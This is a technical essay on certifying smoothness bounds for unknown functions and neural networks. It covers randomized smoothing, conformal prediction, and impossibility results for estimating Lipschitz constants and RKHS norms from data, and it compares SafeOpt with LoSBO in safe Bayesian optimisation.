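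To speed up certification, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces most of the sampling with a calculation. It treats the network as linear around the input, computes how noise spreads through this linear model, and derives a distribution over the class probabilities. The paper reports certification nearly ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing, with higher certified accuracy, and describes the certificates as statistically sound.

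The faster linear approximation can invalidate the guarantee. The radius formula needs a value no higher than the true p, and a linear model can overstate p if the network bends sharply within the range of the noise. A bound on that error would itself be a smoothness assumption. Counting votes avoids this problem because the noisy copies pass through the real network.

### Counting failures

Verification and smoothing both require a network that one can run or inspect at will. For a machine, the most direct evidence is a record of trials. If a system's true failure rate is q, it passes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this probability falls to 5% at q = 0.000998, so a system that passes all 3,000 trials has a failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper limit is close to 3/n.

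The calculation requires no kernel, Lipschitz constant or norm bound, and the system may be arbitrarily irregular. It assumes that the trials are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs in use. The guarantee covers the average over that distribution, not each input.

An attacker searches for inputs that cause failures instead of drawing inputs at random. If one input in a million causes a failure, the bound of 0.1% holds by a wide margin, but an attacker may still find such an input in seconds. Adversarial examples are failures of this kind, and adding random noise to the test images rarely reveals them.

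A change in the distribution can be just as harmful. Suppose a camera system always fails at night, and night images make up 0.05% of the test distribution. A test of 3,000 trials has a 22% chance of including no night images, and the failure rate of 0.05% satisfies the bound. But if half the images in deployment are taken at night, the system fails half the time.

### Conformal prediction in a safe search

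Conformal prediction uses a similar argument to put an error band around a model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts a machine's performance, and an engineer records the size of the model's error at 99 settings. The band's half-width is the 90th smallest of these errors. If the next setting comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the machine's performance falls outside the band with probability at most 10%. If the model is poor, the band is wide, but the 10% limit still holds.

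The rank argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the 100 cases would not change their joint distribution. Safe Bayesian optimisation violates this condition because it chooses each new setting based on earlier results, often at the edge of the explored region, where the model is least accurate.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) uses online conformal prediction to adjust the confidence band after every trial. The algorithm does not need SafeOpt's norm bound, and it lets the user choose a tolerated rate of unsafe trials, α, greater than zero. If each trial shows without noise whether it was safe, at most a fraction α of the trials in a run will be unsafe, for any safety function.

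A simplified rule shows how this is possible. As in SafeOpt, the algorithm tries only settings where μ(x) − βσ(x) is above the safety threshold. It starts with β = 2, raises β by 0.94 after every unsafe trial, and lowers it by 0.06 after every safe one. Whenever β is 5 or more, it instead returns to a setting already known to be safe.

With this rule, β can never reach 5.94. If V of the first 100 trials are unsafe, β ends at

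2 + 0.94·V − 0.06·(100 − V) = V − 4.

Since V − 4 is less than 5.94, V is at most 9. The proof only adds up the adjustments to β, so it holds for any function and any kernel, even if the model is useless. A bad model slows progress, because the algorithm then spends most of its trials on the known safe setting. Smoothness assumptions still affect how well the search performs, but the safety guarantee no longer depends on them.

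The guarantee still requires at least one setting known to be safe, as in SafeOpt, and feedback after each trial on whether it was safe. If this feedback is noisy, Zhang and colleagues guarantee the rate only with a chosen probability, and the user must know a limit on how likely large upward errors are, because upward errors can make an unsafe trial look safe.

Unlike SafeOpt, which aims to avoid every unsafe trial, the conformal method permits a certain number of them and does not limit how bad each one is. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that tests candidate drugs and wants few of them to cause side effects, where a tolerated rate makes sense. A tolerated rate, such as nine unsafe trials in a hundred, does not make sense for a robot that a single bad setting could destroy. The proposal by Fiedler and colleagues aims to avoid all unsafe trials, but it still assumes a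 Lipschitz constant.

Neither version of conformal prediction protects against a worst-case input. The band built from 99 errors covers 90% of ordinary cases, and an attacker can search for the cases it misses. If conditions change, a new error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. The online version responds to change, but only after unsafe trials have occurred.

### Smoothness for most pairs of inputs

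One can also keep the Lipschitz inequality but require it only for most inputs. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, argue that a small global constant is too strict a demand for most trained networks, while a local constant gives no guarantee elsewhere. Their compromise draws two inputs x and x' independently from a distribution D and requires

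P( ‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ k·‖x − x'‖, given that ‖x − x'‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − ε.

When ε = 0 and r is infinite, this is the ordinary Lipschitz condition. With ε = 0.01, the inequality may fail for up to one in a hundred of the pairs within distance r.

The distribution D comes from a generative model, a network g that turns random normal numbers into realistic inputs. The method, PROLIP, analyses one box of these random numbers at a time:

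1. It computes a box that contains every input g can produce from the chosen random numbers.
2. It computes an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant of f over that box of inputs.
3. It computes a lower bound on the probability of the chosen random numbers.

If the bound from step 2 is at most k, a search procedure can count the probability from step 3 towards the proof. No step relies on estimates from samples, so the result is a proof about f and g together. Instead of global smoothness, the method assumes that g describes the real inputs, which Mangal and colleagues consider reasonable because generative models have improved quickly.

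Requiring the two inputs to be close makes the proof harder. Suppose one box with an acceptable constant contains 99% of the probability. Two independent draws both fall into it about 98% of the time, so at most 2% of all pairs can violate the inequality. If 10% of pairs are close, violations could still make up 20% of the close pairs. If only 1% are close, all of them could be violations, and the result guarantees nothing about close pairs. Realistic images are seldom close to one another, so the probability left outside the boxes has to be extremely small.

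The definition also leaves out the usual adversarial example. An attacker adds a carefully chosen pattern to a real image, and the generative model may never produce the result. Even if it can, the altered image may belong to the fraction ε.

### A modulus of continuity measured on data

A proposal from May 2026 replaces the Lipschitz constant with a whole curve. Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, use the modulus of continuity,

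ω(f, t) = the largest change in f between any two inputs at most t apart.

If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its modulus of continuity at distance t is at most L·t, but the modulus can be more informative than L. The function tanh has Lipschitz constant 1, which would allow a change of 100 over a distance of 100, but its modulus never exceeds 2. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its slope grows without bound near zero, but its modulus is √t.

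A known modulus of continuity can certify robustness. Suppose a classifier assigns classes by the sign of √x − 0.5. At x = 1 the score is 0.5, and changing the input by t changes the score by at most √t, so the class cannot change within a distance of 0.25. A certificate based on a global Lipschitz constant would give no radius, because √x has no finite Lipschitz constant near 0.

Because the true modulus is unknown, the proposed method computes a discrete modulus of continuity, which is the largest output change between any two data points at most t apart. This requires only pairs of inputs and outputs, so it works for any architecture. The discrete modulus can never exceed the true one, because the data points are only some of the possible inputs.

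Dölz and colleagues prove that if every possible input lies within r/2 of a data point, and r is no larger than t, the true modulus at t exceeds the measured one by at most 3·ω(f, r). But ω(f, r) is itself a value of the unknown true modulus. If f has a known Lipschitz constant of 2 and r = 0.1, the error is at most 0.6. Without such a constant, the theorem shows that the measured modulus approaches the true one as data accumulate, but not how close it is for a given data set.

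Dölz and colleagues also compared the largest slope between two data points with ECLipsE's bound, for networks that predict house prices in California.

| Layers and width | Largest slope in the data | ECLipsE | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 50 | 5.22 | 4.10 | 134 |
| 3 layers of 200 | 5.60 | 4.45 | 1,010 |
| 5 layers of 200 | 1.95 | 1.80 | 38,800 |
| 20 layers of 50 | 0.00000013 | 0.057 | 1.04 × 10¹² |

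The first three rows contain a contradiction, because ECLipsE is supposed to return an upper bound but two data points show a steeper slope. Dölz and colleagues remark that ECLipsE underestimates the constant for these networks and that the software fell back on its faster version, ECLipsE-Fast. The fallback does not explain the discrepancy, because ECLipsE-Fast should also give an upper bound. The observed slopes are useful because they reveal that one of the calculations must contain an error.

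The values also depend heavily on which pairs the method compares. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the largest slope was 0.179 when the method compared images only within batches of ten, and 0.242 when it compared all 70,000 with each other. More images could raise it further.

Dölz and colleagues use the discrete modulus only as a diagnostic after training, to separate networks that fit the data well from those that vary too little or too much. They do not claim a certificate for unseen inputs, and their result for AlexNet on ImageNet shows why such a claim would fail. The largest slope they found was 0.0106. If this were used as a Lipschitz constant, an image with a margin of 1 would have a certified radius of about 67. But the attacks in the CLEVER study fooled other ImageNet networks at average distances between 0.2 and 0.3.

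## Whether finite data can ever confirm an upper bound on smoothness

Every method that estimates a smoothness constant from samples either returns a lower bound or adds an assumption about the function where it was not sampled. No estimator can avoid this, because for any finite set of samples there are arbitrarily rough functions that agree with all of them.

### A bump between the samples

Suppose someone measures a function on the interval from 0 to 1, without noise, at 101 equally spaced inputs, leaving gaps of width 0.01. A symmetric triangular bump of height 0.1 and width 0.005 fits inside a gap, so adding it to the function changes none of the readings. The bump rises 0.1 over half its width, so its slope is 0.1/0.0025 = 40. If all the readings are zero, they fit the zero function, which has Lipschitz constant 0, and the bump, which has Lipschitz constant 40, equally well.

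Narrowing the bump makes it steeper, so it can be steep without being tall. With a height of 0.0001 and a half-width of 1/400,000, its slope is still 40, although it changes the function by at most 0.0001 anywhere. Taking more samples makes the gaps between them smaller, but a narrower bump still fits in a gap.

Choosing each input based on earlier readings does not help. If such a procedure runs on the zero function until it stops, and then runs again after a bump is added in a gap between the inputs it chose, it gets the same readings. It therefore chooses the same inputs and returns the same answer.

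Random sampling does not help confirm an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant either. If a function is zero except for a bump covering a millionth of the input range, 1,000 uniformly random inputs all miss the bump with probability 99.9%, and the data are then identical to data from the zero function. Suppose a rule returns a valid upper bound in at least 95% of runs for every Lipschitz function. Its answers for the two functions can differ in only 0.1% of runs, so for the zero function it must return at least the bump's maximum slope in at least 94.9% of runs. Since the bump can be arbitrarily steep, the rule must return infinity for the zero function in at least 94.9% of runs.

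A claim such as "the Lipschitz constant is at most 3" covers every pair of inputs. Two inputs 0.5 apart whose outputs differ by 2 give a slope of 4, which is enough to refute it. No finite number of pairs can confirm it unless the domain is finite and the user samples all of it. Digital images form a finite domain, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible CIFAR-10 images, far too many to sample.

### The same argument for the RKHS norm

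The triangular bump does not belong to the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel, because any function in that space that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. Even this restrictive space leaves room for hidden roughness, because a similar construction works for every strictly positive definite kernel on an infinite domain.

Let z be any input that nobody has sampled. Take the kernel function centred on z and subtract its minimum-norm interpolant s_z at the sampled inputs:

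g = k(·, z) − s_z.

1. The function g is zero at every sampled input, because s_z agrees with k(·, z) there.
2. Since s_z is an orthogonal projection of k(·, z), the remainder g is orthogonal to s_z, and its norm is the power function P(z). This is greater than zero, because with a strictly positive definite kernel k(·, z) is never a weighted sum of the other kernel functions.
3. By the reproducing property, g(z) is the inner product of g with k(·, z), which equals g + s_z. Since g is orthogonal to s_z, this leaves g(z) = ‖g‖² = P(z)².

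Now let s be the minimum-norm interpolant of the data. For any number c, the function s + c·g passes through all the samples, and

‖s + c·g‖² = ‖s‖² + c²·P(z)².

Functions that fit the same finite data can have arbitrarily large RKHS norms, so the data cannot give an upper bound on the norm. Wenzel and colleagues describe it as well known that finite data generally give only an underestimate of the RKHS norm.

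The same function g also shows that the noise-free error bound is the tightest possible without further information. If c = √(B² − ‖s‖²)/P(z), then s + c·g has norm exactly B and differs from s at z by c·P(z)² = P(z)·√(B² − ‖s‖²), the largest error the bound allows. In the earlier example, ‖s‖ = 3, P(z) = 0.2 and B = 5, so c is 20 and the difference is 0.8. Both s + 20g and s − 20g fit the data and have norm 5, so an interval around s(z) narrower than ±0.8 would wrongly exclude their values at z.

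### One-sided confidence under noise

Noisy readings can refute a constant with high confidence, though not with certainty, but they still cannot confirm one. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, studied other quantities with this property, such as the number of peaks of a probability density. Data can justify the claim, with 95% confidence, that a density has at least three peaks, but not that it has at most three, because a fourth may be too small to notice.

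Donoho's method takes the smallest number of peaks among all distributions close enough to the data. If the true distribution is one of these, which has probability at least 95%, it has at least that many peaks. Taking the largest number would not give an upper bound, because these distributions include ones with arbitrarily many tiny peaks.

The method depends on semicontinuity, which here means that an arbitrarily small change can add a peak but a sufficiently small change cannot remove one. The Lipschitz constant behaves the same way. Changing a function by 0.0001 was enough to raise its constant from 0 to 40, but if a function climbs by 4 over a distance of 0.1, no change of that size can bring its constant below 39.99.

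Despite its title, *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) gives a lower confidence bound on the Lipschitz constant itself. The unknown function gives the average output at each input of a simulation whose results vary randomly from run to run. The user runs the simulation several times at each of k inputs and records the sample means. The discrepancy of a candidate function is the sum of its distances from these means, each measured in standard errors. The bound is the smallest λ for which some function with Lipschitz constant at most λ has a discrepancy below a cutoff. If the true function's discrepancy exceeds the cutoff with probability α, the true constant is at least as large as this bound with probability at least 1 − α.

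Keslin also sets out to prove that the bound approaches the true constant as the number of inputs grows. The paper proves four lemmas towards this result but does not combine them into a theorem.

Keslin states that nobody can estimate an upper bound without sampling every input, but suggests that the lower bound could "in some sense" serve as one when α is large. A larger α raises the lower bound, so it exceeds the true constant more often.

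The guarantee does not support this suggestion, because it limits how often the bound may exceed the true constant but sets no minimum. With α = 0.95, the bound exceeds the true constant in at most 95% of cases, so a bound that never exceeds it also meets the guarantee.

The substitute can fail badly on the hidden bump. As α approaches 1, the cutoff shrinks to zero and only functions that pass through all the sample means remain, so the bound can never exceed the steepest slope between two means. Suppose the true function is zero apart from the bump of slope 40, and the 101 means have standard errors of 0.001. Neighbouring means then typically differ by about 0.0014, and the steepest slope is almost certainly below 1. With standard errors of 1, the steepest slope would be in the hundreds, which exceeds 40 only because of the noise, so a user could get a safer-looking constant by measuring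 less carefully.

### Why confidence bands cannot adapt to unknown smoothness

Even if data cannot confirm a constant, one might hope for an error band that becomes narrower whenever the function happens to be smooth. Statisticians call this adaptation. They classify functions by an order of smoothness s and a constant M. For s = 1, M limits the function's Lipschitz constant, and for s = 2 it limits the Lipschitz constant of the function's slope. With n noisy readings, the best achievable worst-case error over the whole interval shrinks in proportion to

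(n / ln n)^(−s/(2s+1)).

For a million readings, this factor is 0.024 when s = 1 and 0.011 when s = 2.

The exponent for s = 1 comes from bumps that noise can hide even when samples fall inside them. For example, with 10,000 evenly spaced readings and noise of standard deviation 0.1, a bump of slope 40 and height 0.034 covers about 17 readings. Even a test designed for a bump of this exact shape and position would yield a signal of only 0.8 standard deviations, far too weak to be convincing. In general, noise of standard deviation σ can hide a bump of slope L if its height is at most about (Lσ²/n)^(1/3). The logarithm arises because the bump's position is unknown.

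Some estimators achieve the better rate for smoother functions without knowing s or M, but confidence intervals cannot do the same. Low (1997), in *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, proved this for the value of a probability density at a single point. Patschkowski and Rohde (2016), in *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands*, summarise the result as showing that an interval valid across a range of smoothness cannot have a smaller expected width than a fixed interval designed for the roughest densities in that range.

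In the example with a million readings, a user who allows for s = 1 gets a band about twice as wide as necessary if the function has s = 2, and the ratio grows with the number of readings. Genovese and Wasserman remarked in 2008 that this leaves statisticians close to the true function but unable to prove that they are close.

### Self-similarity, and the constant it requires

Bull (2011), in *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, calls a function "deceptive" if it appears to belong to one smoothness class but is actually rougher. Confidence bands can adapt to unknown smoothness if one assumes that the roughness visible in the data predicts any roughness too fine for the data to show. Giné and Nickl introduced such a condition, called self-similarity, in 2010.

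For s = 1, let B be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f, and let f_j be the function obtained by averaging f over windows that reach a distance 2^(−j) to either side. Averaging changes f by at most B·2^(−j), because no point in the window is further away than that. The condition, as restated by Armstrong (2020), in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, adds a lower limit:

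εB·2^(−j) ≤ max |f_j(x) − f(x)| ≤ B·2^(−j), for every j from some starting level onwards,

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. The lower limit requires the function to have a minimum amount of detail at every scale. For other orders of smoothness, 2^(−js) replaces 2^(−j).

Under this condition, finite data can give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Since f is unknown, the user compares two averaged versions of it, such as f₄ and f₁₀. By the triangle inequality, their largest difference is at least B(ε/16 − 1/1024). Suppose that, ignoring noise, this largest difference is 0.05 in the data. Then B is at most 0.05/0.0303, or about 1.65, if ε = 0.5, and at most about 9.5 if ε = 0.1. If ε = 0.01, the expression in brackets is negative, so the data give no upper bound and the user would have to compare finer averages.

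The condition excludes the bump of slope 40 if it applies at j = 4 and ε is larger than 0.04. It would then require averaging to change the function by at least 40ε/16 = 2.5ε, which is more than 0.1, but averaging cannot change a bump of height 0.1 by more than 0.1.

Bull weakens the condition by requiring substantial detail somewhere in each range of scales from 2^(−j) to 2^(−ρj), instead of at every scale. The user also chooses ρ. Under this condition, Bull constructs a band that adapts to both s and M and is "honest", meaning that the user can know how many readings are enough for the stated coverage, whichever function in the class is the true one. A dishonest band also reaches the correct coverage eventually, but the number of readings needed depends on the unknown function.

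Bull also proves that the condition can hardly be weakened. If the ranges of scales may widen without limit, no band, even a dishonest one, can adapt to a continuous range of s.

Armstrong calculates that assuming self-similarity widens the band by a factor proportional to ε^(−1/(2s+1)), which makes it about as wide as if the user had stated the constant B/ε. For s = 1, the factor is about 2.2 when ε = 0.1 and 10 when ε = 0.001. The user cannot avoid this by estimating ε from the data, because a band that must be valid for ε = 0.001 is widened by the full factor even if the true function satisfies the condition with a much larger ε.

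Armstrong proves that adaptation to the constant is impossible if the lower limit on roughness is a fixed number rather than proportional to B. In that case, for s = 1, allowing for Lipschitz constants up to 1,000 makes the band about ten times as wide as allowing only for 1, even if the true constant is 1.

Arguably, all statistics needs assumptions of this kind. A confidence interval for an average, for instance, requires some limit on how often extreme values occur. Armstrong answers that the exact limit stops affecting the interval's width as the sample grows, whereas ε affects the band's width at any sample size. Armstrong's results rule out a practical method if "practical" means that the user chooses no such constants. Armstrong is less pessimistic if users can interpret ε.

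ε has some advantages over B. It is a ratio, so it does not depend on the units of measurement, and an engineer who has studied similar machines may find it easier to judge. Bull suggests that users could also set ε and ρ by convention, as they do with the 95% confidence level. The comparison is weak because ε is a claim about the function, which a convention cannot make true, whereas the confidence level sets how often the user is willing to be wrong.

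### How rare deceptive functions are

One reply is that functions with hidden bumps are mathematical curiosities, and Bull makes this precise. The functions that fail the self-similarity condition for every choice of ε and ρ are "nowhere dense", which means that every region of the class, however small, contains functions they cannot approximate. Bull also defines a random way to generate functions and proves that it produces one that fails the condition in this way with probability zero.

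The second result depends heavily on how Bull generates the functions. Each is a sum of wavelets (short waves of different widths and positions), with every coefficient drawn independently and uniformly from its permitted range. With a starting level of 3, ρ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the first range of scales contains 120 coefficients. A random function fails the condition there only if all 120 are less than half their permitted size, which has probability 2⁻¹²⁰. Functions generated this way are almost certain to be rough at every scale, unlike the performance of a machine that is nearly constant except for one sudden drop.

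A condition that excludes only mathematically rare functions can still exclude ordinary ones. Patschkowski and Rohde wanted bands that are narrower wherever the function is locally smoother, so they considered requiring self-similarity on every subinterval. With the usual kernels, this would exclude the triangular density, which consists of two straight lines, and any density with a constant piece, because a straight line violates the lower limit on fine detail. They had to relax the condition to admit such examples.

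If deceptive functions are rare among the systems a user meets, a band based on self-similarity will usually be valid. This is useful for someone who analyses many data sets and can accept occasional failures, but it does not establish that a particular machine is safe. Steep local changes are also not unusual in control, as the earlier example of a system on the edge of instability showed. The rarity of deceptive functions is irrelevant if an adversary supplies the function.

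### What surviving a test is worth

Another reply is that a stated constant can at least be refuted. Any new pair of readings could disprove the claim that L = 2, and a claim that has held up across a thousand well-spread readings deserves more trust than an untested one.

There is good reason to state a smoothness assumption with a numerical bound, because finite data can't refute it without one. Any finite set of noise-free readings is consistent with a function that is Lipschitz with some unspecified constant, since joining the readings with straight lines gives such a function. Membership of an RKHS can't be refuted either, since the interpolant of any finite data set is a member. Rapid growth in the norms of the interpolants is a useful warning sign that a function is outside the RKHS, but it isn't proof. Wenzel and colleagues say that such a function is easy to detect because these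 norms grow without limit, though a finite series of growing norms also fits a member with a very large norm.

Suppose someone measures the slope at 3,000 random inputs and it never exceeds 2. By the same calculation as for failure counts, we can say with 95% confidence that the slope exceeds 2 on less than about 0.1% of inputs. Finite data can therefore confirm a limit on the slope for most inputs, but this does not limit the function's values everywhere. On the interval from 0 to 1, the remaining 0.1% may be a stretch of length 0.001, and the function can fall by any amount within it.

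### Assuming a shape instead of a number

Dümbgen (2003) argues in *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* that limits on smoothness are hard to justify in practice, but assumptions about a curve's shape are often plausible. For example, the average height of children rises with age, and household spending on certain goods rises with income, sometimes at a decreasing rate.

Suppose f never decreases, and noise-free readings give f(0.3) = 2 and f(0.4) = 2.5. Between these inputs, f must stay between 2 and 2.5, because leaving that range would require it to decrease somewhere. This guarantee doesn't require a smoothness constant, but it doesn't provide one either, since f could climb from 2 to 2.5 over an arbitrarily short distance.

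Convexity does give a bound on the Lipschitz constant. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so the slopes between samples on either side limit the slope in the middle. If the readings at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1, 4 and 9, the slope between 1 and 2 is at least 1 and at most 5. Four readings have confirmed a local Lipschitz constant of at most 5, given convexity. (If the function is x², the true local constant is 4.)

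Dümbgen's bands apply the same reasoning to noisy data. If f never decreases, its average over any interval to the left of x is at most f(x), and its average over any interval to the right is at least f(x). Short intervals give averages closer to f(x), and long ones reduce the noise. The method uses all intervals at once, with an allowance for noise that depends only on the interval's length, the amount of data and the confidence level. The band at x runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit.

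The resulting band has the stated coverage for every nondecreasing function and still narrows at the best possible rate for functions with smoothness up to s = 1. A similar band for convex functions adapts to s between 1 and 2. Low had already noted that adaptation is possible in some classes of densities with a restricted shape.

Assuming a shape, such as monotonicity or convexity, requires no numerical bound, but finite data can only refute the assumption, never confirm it. A bump of height 0.0001 between sampled points can make a nondecreasing function decrease somewhere or a convex function lose its convexity. However, an engineer may be able to derive the shape from how a machine works. For instance, more heating power does not make a tank of water colder. Such reasoning helps less often in controller tuning, because performance usually rises up to some best setting and then falls.

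Assuming a formula for f is stronger still. If f is known to be a polynomial of degree at most three, four noise-free readings at distinct inputs determine it, and its Lipschitz constant on any interval can then be calculated. The earlier proof fails here because the only polynomial of degree at most three that vanishes at all four inputs is zero. Wooding and colleagues assume a list of terms for a control system, which has the same effect.

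### Why the argument does not apply to a known network

Both proofs replace a function with another that has the same values at the samples. But a user who has the network also has its weights, which determine the output at every input. A network with a hidden bump therefore has different weights from one without it.

Three ReLU neurons are enough to produce the triangular bump centred on a:

40·ReLU(x − a + 1/400) − 80·ReLU(x − a) + 40·ReLU(x − a − 1/400).

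If *a* lies in the middle of a gap between samples, adding these neurons to a network with one input changes none of the 101 outputs, but anyone with the weights can see the neurons and account for them. For these three neurons alone, the product bound is √3 × √(40² + 80² + 40²), or about 170. That is more than four times the true Lipschitz constant of 40, but it is a valid upper bound and requires no samples.

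Calculating an upper bound for a network depends on having access to its weights. If a company lets customers send inputs to its network but keeps the weights secret, no number of queries will give the customers an upper bound, just as no number of measurements would give one for a machine. The company could calculate and publish a bound, but customers would have to trust the calculation.

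## What happens when the assumed constant is too small or too large

Finite data cannot confirm an upper bound on the smoothness of an unknown function, so users have to assume one that may be wrong. If the assumed bound is too small, unsafe inputs can be certified as safe. A bound that is too large keeps the certificate sound but may leave so few inputs certified that a search cannot begin. Fiedler and colleagues measured both effects in SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches only among inputs it has certified as safe, and proposed a replacement whose safety does not depend on the RKHS norm bound B.

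### A fixed β is an unstated norm bound

SafeOpt's guarantee requires β to equal B plus a noise term, but implementers used fixed numbers instead. Fiedler et al. report β values of 2 (Berkenkamp et al., tuning quadrotor controllers in 2016), 3 (Helwa et al.; Baumann et al.) and 4 (Sukhija et al.). Such values have worked in many applications, but a user with a strict safety requirement cannot find a suitable β by trial and error because the trials could themselves be unsafe.

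*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) defends β = 2 as a guarantee for each trial separately, rather than for the whole run. Even if f were a sample from the Gaussian process, its value at any one input would fall below the band with a probability of 2.3%, so a run of 100 trials could include two or three unsafe ones on average.

Fiedler and colleagues tested how often the band with β = 2 contains such a function. They generated 100 functions of norm 10, drew 10,000 noisy data sets for each and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. On average, a function left the band somewhere on 27% of its data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so most of the failures must have come from functions that left the band on most of their data sets.

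The experiment's design may have contributed to this failure rate. The paper says that the sampled inputs lay between 0 and 1 but that the check covered −2 to 2. If both statements are correct, some of the failures occurred far from any reading, where the band is ±2 and a function of norm 10 can reach 10.

A fixed β implies a bound on the function's norm. In the later comparison of algorithms, the noise never exceeds 0.01, λ and δ are both 0.01, and each run has 20 trials, which puts the noise term in Abbasi-Yadkori's formula between about 0.4 and 1. Setting β = 2 therefore means assuming a norm of at most 1.6, and β = 4 means assuming at most 3.6, whereas the test functions had a norm of 10.

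### Unsafe runs and searches that never start

The main experiment ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions of norm 10. The safety threshold was slightly below each function's average value, so only part of the range was safe. The table gives the results for SafeOpt and for LoSBO, the proposed replacement. Final performance is scaled so that 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's true maximum.

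| Algorithm and setting | Never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

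Averages understate the danger of a wrong bound. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. With B = 2.5, only 0.859% of all runs were unsafe, below the 1% that δ = 0.01 allows, but on the worst function the rate was more than thirteen times that limit. An engineer tuning one machine has only one function and cannot know whether it resembles the average or the worst.

With the correct bound, none of the million runs was unsafe, although the guarantee would have allowed 10,000 unsafe runs. This suggests that the confidence bound itself is very cautious, and the first column shows the downside of that caution.

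The formula for the band explains why so many searches never started. After one reading at an isolated input, σ(x) is about 0.1 under the stated settings, so the band is about ±0.2 with β = 2, about ±1.0 with B = 10 and about ±2.0 with B = 20. SafeOpt can certify a neighbouring input only if the function's estimated value there exceeds the threshold by more than this margin. Measuring the same input repeatedly narrows the band, but after 20 readings it is still ±0.23 with B = 10 and ±0.46 with B = 20. A search that starts 0.1 above the threshold would therefore never leave its starting point.

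Some of this cost comes from the choice of λ, the noise variance that the user enters. Noise spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01 has a variance of about 0.00003, some 300 times smaller than the value used. By the same formula, λ = 0.0001 would reduce the band's extent after one reading from 1.0 to about 0.14 with B = 10, and the guarantee would still hold. The figure of 30.40% is thus not the unavoidable price of a correct norm bound. (Where the paper introduces the worst function, it describes the noise as normal with variance 0.01, in which case λ would be appropriate and the noise term larger.)

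Each starting input came from the same safe region as the function's maximum, so no unsafe valley separated the two. Many starting inputs were therefore already good, which explains how SafeOpt with B = 20 could reach 76.69% in the performance column although two-thirds of its runs never started. For the same reason, the experiment did not test how well any of the algorithms performs when the safe region is divided.

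### Why a margin of caution does not solve the problem

Engineers usually add a margin to an uncertain number, but this doesn't work for the norm bound. They can design a beam for 20 tonnes when it may have to carry 10, because they know roughly how large the load is and a stronger beam still does its job. The norm isn't known even roughly, and a bound that is much too large makes the certificate too weak to be useful.

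Suppose the true norm is 10 and a user doubles every estimate of B to be safe. An estimate of 5 gives B = 10, which is correct. An estimate of 1 gives B = 2, which is smaller than the value that caused unsafe runs in the table. A perfect estimate of 10 gives B = 20, and two-thirds of the searches never start. Doubling therefore helps only if the estimate is about half the true norm.

The bound is hard to choose because the norm depends on the kernel as well as the function. In the tests of Wenzel and colleagues, changing the Matérn kernel changed the sine wave's norm by a factor of 14. The smallest bound in the table is dangerously small and the largest mostly prevents any search, yet they differ by only a factor of 8.

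A bound that looks correct can be too small if the kernel's length scale is wrong. In another experiment, SafeOpt used the right value of B, but its Matérn kernel had four times the length scale of the kernel that generated the functions. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel in one dimension, this change can multiply a function's norm by up to 8, so a bound of 10 may need to be 80. Fiedler and colleagues report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. One of these figures must be wrong, since the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average, but both are far above the permitted 1%.

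The trade-off also appears in tasks closer to real control problems. Tokmak and colleagues, who estimate the norm bound B from samples, ran SafeOpt on simulated machines for comparison. With a small B, it frequently made unsafe trials, some of which crashed a simulated lunar lander. With a large B, it mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early. On two legged robots with six and eight adjustable settings, it hardly explored even with the small B, because the grid of candidate settings was too coarse, a problem that a smaller B would not have solved.

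### LoSBO: safety without the kernel

The replacement is called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It keeps SafeOpt's Gaussian process model for choosing which safe input to measure next, but the model no longer decides which inputs are safe. That decision uses only a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the noise, as in Lipschitz interpolation. After a reading y at an input z, LoSBO adds to the safe set every input x for which

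y − E − L · d(z, x) ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold.

The proof that every trial is safe proceeds by induction. The starting inputs are safe by assumption. Suppose that every input in the set so far is safe, and that a reading y at one of them, z, adds a new input x. The noise limit gives f(z) ≥ y − E, and the Lipschitz constant gives f(x) ≥ f(z) − L · d(z, x). Together,

f(x) ≥ y − E − L · d(z, x) ≥ h,

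so x is safe as well. Since LoSBO only ever measures inputs in the safe set, it never makes an unsafe trial.

The argument uses neither the kernel nor β, so the guarantee has no failure probability and holds even if the function lies outside the RKHS. The user may also change β or the length scale during a run, which would undermine SafeOpt's guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues set β in LoSBO to 2, the value that made SafeOpt unsafe. They suspect the narrow band even helps, because it makes the search more optimistic.

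In the comparison, LoSBO used E = 0.02, twice the largest possible noise. The doubling is meant to prevent false alarms, and the proof does not require it. For example, if the true value is 0.005 above the threshold and the noise is −0.01, the reading falls below the threshold, and an operator might stop the machine although nothing was wrong.

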